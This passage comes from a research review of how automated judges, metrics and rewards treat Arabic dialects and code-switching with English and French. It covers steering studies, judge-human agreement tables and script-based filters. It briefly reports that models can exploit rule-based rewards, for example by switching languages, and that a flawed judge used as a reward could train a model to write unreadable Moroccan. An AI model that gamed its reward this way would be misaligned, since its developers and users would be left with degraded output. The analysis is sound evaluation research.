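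The comparison covered only meaning and fluency. Nobody checked the scores GPT-5 gave for using the right variety of Arabic, although these differed more between models than its other scores did.

### A judge that missed bad Moroccan

Elozeiri and colleagues did check dialect scores, on a much larger sample. They wanted to make two Arabic-centred models, ALLaM 7B and Fanar 9B, write more dialect without retraining them. One method, vector steering, takes the average difference between a model's activations for dialect sentences and for their MSA equivalents, and adds it to the model's activations as it writes. Another amplifies individual neurons associated with the dialect.

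The researchers collected 300 answers from each model in Egyptian, Moroccan, Saudi and Syrian, without steering and with each of the two methods, for a total of 7,200. Eight annotators, two for each dialect, scored the answers on the same four scales as the judge without knowing which model had written them.

The table gives agreement as weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

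| Item | Judge and annotators | The two annotators | Judge within one point of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect authenticity | 0.78 | 0.76 | 84% |
| MSA formality | 0.66 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Coherence | 0.28 | 0.51 | 74% |
| Fluency | 0.14 | 0.51 | 85% |

On authenticity, the judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because the researchers measured its agreement with the average of two annotators' scores, which is steadier than one person's score. On fluency, the judge was within a point of the annotators 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.14. If most answers deserve a 4 or 5, a judge can stay within a point without telling which are more fluent.

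Elozeiri and colleagues call the judge a reliable proxy for human assessment in their setting. Their figures support this for dialect authenticity but not for fluency, and they acknowledge elsewhere that the judge has blind spots. The clearest example is Fanar, whose answers were almost entirely MSA before steering. These are its average scores before and after vector steering:

| Dialect | Fluency, annotators | Fluency, judge | Coherence, annotators | Coherence, judge |
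|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 4.81 → 4.28 | 4.13 → 4.48 | 4.65 → 3.87 | 4.24 → 4.54 |
| Moroccan | 3.86 → 2.18 | 3.87 → 4.21 | 3.70 → 2.53 | 3.89 → 4.07 |
| Syrian | 4.82 → 4.41 | 4.14 → 4.06 | 4.64 → 4.08 | 4.25 → 4.30 |

In Moroccan Arabic, the annotators rated the steered answers far less fluent and coherent, while the judge scored them slightly higher on both. With authenticity included, the annotators' average fell from 3.01 to 2.66 and the judge's rose from 2.94 to 4.06. A developer who relied on the judge would have adopted a change that Moroccans thought made the answers worse. The Egyptian fluency and coherence scores also moved in opposite directions, but the annotators' overall average rose because the answers had become much more authentic.

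This judge's mistake favours dialect. Its prompt named the target dialect and asked for all four scores at once, so the judge may have raised its fluency score because the answer was in the right dialect. Scoring fluency with a separate prompt that does not name a dialect would test this. If a developer used this judge's scores as a reward, the chat model could learn to write unreadable Moroccan, much as the NUS-IDS models did when their training pairs rewarded only dialect.

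The judge's scores still reflected some damage that ADI2 did not capture. When the researchers increased the steering strength for Moroccan, ADI2 kept rising at settings where the judge's scores fell.

### Accuracy and dialect in Egyptian translations

Jon and colleagues evaluated 100 Egyptian translations from each of four models by hand, with separate scores for accuracy and dialect:

| Model | Accuracy, of 100 | Dialect, of 100 | Mean |
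|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 70B | 94.6 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96.3 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Command-R | 93.4 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 93.0 | 36.4 | 64.7 |

The models differ little in accuracy. EuroLLM conveyed the meaning almost as well as the others but usually wrote in MSA, so its mean score depends mainly on how much weight the scoring gives to dialect.

The researchers report that the judge's average scores for the four models correlated well with the human means, but they warn that the sample is small. With only four models and EuroLLM far behind the other three, almost any measure that scores it well below them would produce a high correlation. The human mean gives dialect half the weight, and the judge's prompt takes off half the points for a completely wrong dialect, so part of the agreement comes from using similar weights. The high correlation does not show that the judge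 can tell which of two Egyptian translations is better.

The choice of judge may matter as well. Jon and colleagues also asked language models to name the dialect of each sentence. Gemma 3 27B labelled noticeably more sentences as Lebanese than Jais 2 70B did, even in translations meant for other countries. If a judge with the same tendency applied the 50-point deduction, it could mislabel a good Jordanian translation as Lebanese and deduct half its marks.

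### Signs of a preference for MSA

None of these three studies had a judge choose between equally good answers in MSA and dialect. The judges scored one answer at a time, and the prompt usually specified a target variety. A judge that penalises MSA because the prompt asked for Egyptian may still prefer MSA when the prompt doesn't specify a variety.

The most direct sign of such a preference comes from COMET, a model trained to score translations, which Jon and colleagues also tested. Because of this training, it is closer to a reward model than to a prompted judge, and users cannot specify which variety they want. COMET penalised correct dialectal translations and favoured MSA. Giving it a reference translation in the dialect only partly solved the problem.

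GPT-5's scores for human translations in the study by Al Kautsar and colleagues are harder to interpret. The model gave the dialect versions an average of 4.00 for fluency and the MSA versions 4.71. An OpenAI model had drafted the MSA text, which native speakers then revised and translated into dialect. The researchers acknowledge that some dialect versions still read like translations. The dialect versions may in fact be less fluent, or GPT-5 may have favoured text that began as another OpenAI model's draft.

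GPT-5's scores for its own translations are also evidence that it does not simply mark down dialect. It gave them 4.70 for fluency in dialect and 4.88 in MSA, a much smaller gap. Its dialect translations were just as dialectal as the human ones, as measured by ALDi. GPT-5 may therefore have marked down the way people write dialect more than dialect itself, or its own translations may have been smoother.

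Earlier research may explain both patterns. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language bias in judges, reviews findings that judges favour their own output and, more generally, text they find predictable. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* notes that language models learn from far more MSA than dialect, so judges may find MSA more predictable and prefer it to human-written Egyptian Arabic. This is only an inference, and a clear instruction to match the user's dialect might outweigh any such effect.

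*Fairness or Fluency?* also cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. Those judges too scored one answer at a time. The paper investigates whether the bias also affects choices between two answers.

### A pairwise test for judges

The matched answers proposed earlier for reward models would also work for judges. For each question in dialect, the judge would choose between an MSA answer and a dialectal one that native speakers had found equally good. Judges sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, so researchers should present each pair in both orders.

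Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of MSA and Egyptian answers, seeing each pair in both orders. It chooses MSA both times for 40 pairs and Egyptian both times for 10. For the other 50, its choice changes with the order, which shows an effect of position because the answers are the same. Among the 50 pairs with consistent choices, the judge prefers MSA four times as often as Egyptian. A developer who had shown each pair only once, with the MSA answer first, could have counted up to 90 wins for MSA.

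Researchers could repeat the test with three prompts: one that asks only for the better answer, one that tells the judge to match the user's variety, and one that applies the genre rule. If the preference for MSA disappears under the second prompt, developers can fix the problem by adding that instruction. If it remains, they need a different judge or human labels for pairs that mix varieties. Researchers should also include pairs in which the dialectal answer is incoherent, because the steering study suggests that a judge told to value dialect may choose it anyway.

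## How answers that mix Arabic with English or French are judged

Many Arabic speakers mix English or French into their dialect, which linguists call code-switching. A rater or an automated judge may have to compare a mixed answer with one entirely in Arabic. An instruction to match the user's dialect leaves unclear whether the answer should also use the user's foreign words. Some automatic measures give answers lower scores for containing Latin letters, even when the mixing is natural.

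### Ordinary mixing and accidental slips

In Egypt and the Gulf, English mostly supplies terms from technology and office work. French is more common in Lebanon and the Maghreb. These constructed messages are examples:

| Place | Message | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | عندي deadline بكرة ولسه ما خلصتش الـ presentation | I have a deadline tomorrow and still haven't finished the presentation |
| Gulf | أبغى أسوي update للتطبيق | I want to update the app |
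| Lebanon | بدي آخد rendez-vous عند الحكيم | I want to make an appointment with the doctor |
| Morocco | نسيت le mot de passe ديال le compte ديالي | I forgot my account password |

Arabizi is a choice of script, so it can occur with or without mixing languages. The Egyptian could have started her message with "3andi deadline bokra", where 3 stands for the letter ع, but many Arabizi messages contain no foreign words.

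A single foreign word may also be a borrowing that speakers no longer think of as foreign. *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* (Heredia, Labaka and colleagues, 2025), a study of English and Spanish, counted a sentence as mixed only if it had at least two words from each language. That rule excludes English sentences whose only Spanish word is "tequila". It would also exclude the Gulf and Lebanese messages above.

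A chat model can also slip into another language by accident, as in this constructed answer to the coffee stain question:

اغسل البقعة بمية ساقعة على طول، وبعدين حط عليها немного خل.

The Russian word means "a little", for which Egyptians say شوية. Nobody who asks in Egyptian Arabic expects Russian, so this is clearly an error. An accidental switch into English is harder to identify, because some users would write the same word themselves. The user's message is the best evidence, since "a little" in English would be odd in a reply to someone who had written only Arabic.

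Software can easily find some mixing errors. The developers of Jais 3 removed 14,738 Arabizi answers that had Arabic letters inside words, which nobody would write on purpose. They also automatically checked their dialect conversations for unwanted switches into other languages. Whether a switch into English is unwanted depends on the user and the topic.

### What the rater has to decide

Suppose an Egyptian user writes:

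الـ laptop بيسخن أوي لما بفتح Photoshop، أعمل إيه؟

("The laptop gets very hot when I open Photoshop, what do I do?") One answer uses English terms:

اقفل البرامج اللي شغالة في الـ background ونضف الـ fan.

The other uses Arabic ones:

اقفل البرامج اللي شغالة في الخلفية ونضف المروحة.

Both mean "Close the programs running in the background and clean the fan." A rater who only asks whether the answer mixes languages as the user did will pick the first. But المروحة is an everyday word, so using the English "fan" adds little. "Laptop" is more useful, because few Egyptians would use its MSA equivalent, الحاسوب المحمول, in conversation. The rater has to judge each term separately. If the answer sends the user to an English menu, it should also give the English label, even to someone who writes only in Arabic, because she has to find it on the screen.

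Script is a separate choice, since the same word can be written "laptop" or لاب توب. Arabic letters keep the whole sentence running right to left, while Latin letters make the word easier to match to a product name. For users who write entirely in Arabizi, the best script may depend on the country, since the survey described earlier found that people match each other's script more in some countries than in others.

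The general case for mirroring applies here too, and keeping a user's foreign terms can also make an answer easier to understand. An Algerian who studied engineering in French may know the French name of a machine part and never have used the Arabic one. Heredia and colleagues' review of the linguistics literature notes that mixing languages can express identity in migrant communities, while speakers of a minority language may see it as an intrusion by the majority language. Some Maghrebi users may also see French, the language of the former colonial power, as an intrusion, even if they use it every day.

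The case against mirroring a user's mix of languages is that a few foreign words are weak evidence of what the user wants to read. Someone who writes "laptop" may not read English well, and a user may type in Arabizi only because of the keyboard at hand. A model that tries to match the user's proportion of English may also use English where no Egyptian would.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the user's foreign terms and add new ones only where the Arabic equivalent would be less familiar. Under that rule, the best answer about the laptop might use the English word "background" and the Arabic word for "fan".

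### When a filter decides that an answer is not Arabic

In AMIYA, Robinson and colleagues gave an ADI2 score of zero to any text that a language identification program did not recognise as Arabic. This makes sense when a model ignores the request and answers in English, but it could also give a zero to an answer that a Moroccan would find natural.

One foreign term is unlikely to make a program classify an answer as something other than Arabic. The contest paper prints an excerpt from the Maastricht system's answer in Moroccan Arabic, which gives advice on starting a technology company and writes "AI" in Latin letters. The rest of the excerpt is in Arabic script, so a program would have little reason to classify it differently.

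An answer with more French is at greater risk. These constructed replies to the Moroccan who forgot his password all mean "You need to change your account password":

| Version | Reply | Share of letters that are Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| French terms in Latin letters | خاصك تبدل le mot de passe ديال le compte ديالك | 46% |
| Arabizi | khassek tbeddel le mot de passe dyal le compte dyalek | 0% |
| French terms in Arabic letters | خاصك تبدل المودباس ديال الكونط ديالك | 100% |
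| Arabic terms | خاصك تبدل كلمة السر ديال الحساب ديالك | 100% |

The first three sound nearly the same when read aloud. A program that assigns one language to each text could still label the first as French and might not recognise the second as Arabic. Both replies would then score zero, while the third could get a high ADI2 score.

In an invented example, a model's answers would average 0.70 without the filter, but the filter rejects 30 out of every 100, and those score zero. If the rejected answers are as good on average as the rest, the model's average falls to 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49. A model that wrote the same sentences in Arabic letters would keep its 0.70, even if its users preferred Arabizi. The real loss would depend on the identification program.

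In the contest, the loss was probably small, because the dialect prompts came from collections written mainly in Arabic script. A system that copied the user's script would rarely have produced Arabizi. But one of the training sources, the Darija Open Dataset, has about 50,000 Moroccan sentences and includes both Arabic and Latin script, because Moroccans use both. A team that trained on it could have lost points for teaching its model a normal way of writing Moroccan. The risk is greater if a developer uses the same filter on real conversations, where many users write in Arabizi.

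### Latin letters in training data and rewards

Similar rules can remove mixed text before a model learns from it. The developers of Jais 3 generated questions and answers about the 22 countries of the Arab League, about 70% of them in dialect, and discarded answers that were less than 55% Arabic. The first password reply falls below that limit both by letters (17 of 37) and by words (4 of 10). A longer answer with a few French terms would pass, so the rule mainly removes the most heavily mixed answers.

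One of the developers' default filters rejected text with too many capital letters. It counted only letters that have upper and lower case, which Arabic letters don't, so an acronym such as CNN could make an Arabic paragraph count as all capitals. The filter removed 22.4% of one news source before the developers found the fault.

*Jais 3* also describes a penalty for Latin letters during reinforcement learning. It applies to the instruction-following prompts, which make up about 40% of the standard mixture. The reward starts from the share of the prompt's requirements that an answer meets, and software subtracts penalties for faults such as repetition. The language penalty grows with the share of letters in the wrong script, up to 0.2. If an answer uses substantial amounts of the wrong script, its total reward is capped at zero.

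Suppose a prompt has two requirements. A heavily mixed answer that meets both scores at most 0, while an answer entirely in Arabic letters that meets only one can score 0.5. Training would favour the second answer, although it did less of what the user asked. The penalty would be tiny for a long answer with only one word in Latin letters, such as "laptop".

The developers added these penalties because models can exploit rule-based rewards, including by switching languages. They waive the language penalty for code and structured output, but the published description has no exception for terms that the user wrote in English. The software could easily make one by ignoring any Latin-letter word that also appears in the prompt. This would protect "laptop" and "Photoshop" but not "background", so the penalty would still discourage English terms that the user had not used.

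### When people and metrics mark mixing down

Human evaluators can also treat mixing as a fault. In their manual analysis of Egyptian translations, Jon and colleagues listed "unnatural codeswitching" among the dialect errors, along with the use of MSA or another dialect. The category may cover switches between MSA and Egyptian as well as switches into English. The word "unnatural" implies that some mixing is acceptable, but evaluators need to agree on what counts as ordinary. An evaluator who uses English terms at work may accept "deadline", while another might mark it as an error.

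Metrics that compare a translation with a reference text can give it a lower score for writing a word in a different script from the reference. Jon and colleagues standardised variant spellings of Arabic letters before calculating these scores, which helps when two people spell a dialect word differently but does not make "laptop" match لاب توب.

An automated judge can handle changes of script if its prompt covers them. For a test of reasoning over long documents, the Jais 3 developers kept proper names in Latin letters in the reference answers and instructed the judge to match names across scripts. A similar instruction for technical terms would stop the judge from marking an answer wrong because of its script, but would not indicate which script a user prefers.

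### An English–Spanish test of a judge

The closest experiment on how a judge compares mixed text with unmixed text used English and Spanish, not Arabic. Heredia and colleagues took sentences that people had written in a mix of the two languages and had a language model translate them into English. They then trained three models to turn the English back into mixed text, and gave two larger models only five examples of the task in the prompt.

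For 210 sentences, 14 annotators compared the five systems' outputs and the original in pairs, making 3,150 comparisons in all. The researchers told them to consider the presence and naturalness of mixing first, then content and fluency, then spelling. GPT-4o acted as the judge in a set-up that mimicked the human one. The table converts the published scores into the share of comparisons each version won, with a tie counting as half a win:

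| Version | Annotators | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 77% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to mix | 55% | 42% |
| NLLB, a translation model, trained to mix | 48% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained to mix | 46% | 39% |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 39% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, five examples | 35% | 55% |

The judge, GPT-4o, ranked the two larger models just below the original sentences, while the annotators ranked them last. The larger models often wrote fluent sentences in only one language. On sentences similar to the training data, GPT-4o made 50 errors, the fewest of any system, but 45 were errors in mixing languages. Heredia and colleagues suggest that the judge judged by style and fluency, while the annotators followed the instruction to prioritise mixing. GPT-4o may also have favoured its own output, but this would not explain why it rated Llama 3.3 so highly.

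The judge's scores for individual outputs had a correlation of only 0.35 with the annotators' scores, and metrics based on a reference text had correlations of at most 0.09. On a set of literary sentences, copying the English input without any Spanish got a chrF score of 58, while the best model got 39, so a developer who relied on chrF would have chosen a system that never mixed the two languages.

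The researchers had told the annotators to reward mixed text, so the annotators' ranking is not evidence that people prefer it. The result suggests that a judge may choose a fluent unmixed sentence even when the task is to mix languages. If a judge did this with Egyptian answers and a developer used its choices as preference labels, the chat model would learn to avoid English terms that its users expect.

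### A Chinese–English test of stable preferences

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, tested whether judges keep the same preference when the prompt and both answers change language. The experiment used LLMBar, a set of 419 English prompts, each with two answers and a label for the one that follows the instruction better. A language model, told to preserve all errors, rewrote every prompt and both answers once in Chinese and once in a mixture of Chinese and English. This experiment did not test Arabic either.

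Four judges then chose between the answers in each version. Switching from English to the Chinese or mixed version changed 10.7–14.4% of their choices. The mixed version lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 5.8 points, with the smallest loss for DeepSeek V4 Flash and the largest for GPT-4.1 mini. The losses were similar in Chinese, so mixing languages caused no obvious difficulty beyond that of switching from English.

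Some of the changes may come from the rewriting itself. Between 9.1% and 13.8% of choices still changed after excluding 19 items that an automatic check had flagged as risky, but that check looked for problems such as missing text and altered numbers, so it could have missed subtler changes in meaning. Judges also changed their choices for other reasons. Swapping the order of the answers changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's choices in English. A version reworded in English would have shown how many choices change with any rewording.

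The judges did not systematically prefer English. When Yin had them compare an English answer with its Chinese translation, they called it a tie in 82–98% of cases, depending on the judge. In the remaining cases, all four judges chose the Chinese version more often.

Less accurate labels give weaker guidance in preference training. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy was 78.8% in English and 73.0% in the mixed version. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this drop would shrink the reward gap between better and worse answers from about 1.3 to 1.0. But in the mixed version, both answers in each pair used the same mixture, so the experiment does not show whether a judge would mark down a mixed answer next to an unmixed one.

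### Testing Arabizi, and the gap for French

Jais 3's developers test Arabizi mainly as a conversion task. They generated 206,249 training examples that convert text between Arabic script and Arabizi, with instructions to change only the script and allow natural variation in spelling. Of these, 82.5% passed quality checks, compared with 94.3% of the translation examples.

Without long reasoning, the 3.7-billion-parameter model scored about 81 out of 100 for Egyptian conversion and 79 for Moroccan before reinforcement learning, and both scores rose by about 3 points afterwards. With long reasoning, the Moroccan score rose by 5.9 points and the Egyptian score fell by 2.7. The penalty for Latin letters therefore did not clearly damage the model's ability to convert text on request. The scores don't measure whether the model will reply in Arabizi when a user writes in it.

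They also provide little information about French. The developers made their large Arabizi collection by rendering English web text in Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine and Moroccan forms. Text adapted from English is unlikely to contain French where a Moroccan would use it. A model trained on this collection could learn to spell Moroccan Arabic in Latin letters but still write "password" instead of "mot de passe".

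The Arabic studies described here did not have speakers choose between a mixed answer and an unmixed one with the same content. Bawa and colleagues studied in 2020 whether multilingual users prefer chatbots that mix languages, and researchers could study the same question with Arabic speakers. For Arabic and French, they would need raters who use both languages daily, and replies like the four about the password, to separate a preference for French terms from a preference for Latin letters.

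Some material for writing mixed-language answers already exists. Casablanca, a collection of transcribed speech that Robinson and colleagues supplied for AMIYA, marks where speakers switch languages and includes speech from Algeria, Morocco and Mauritania. It does not cover Tunisia or Lebanon, so researchers would need other recordings or messages from those countries.
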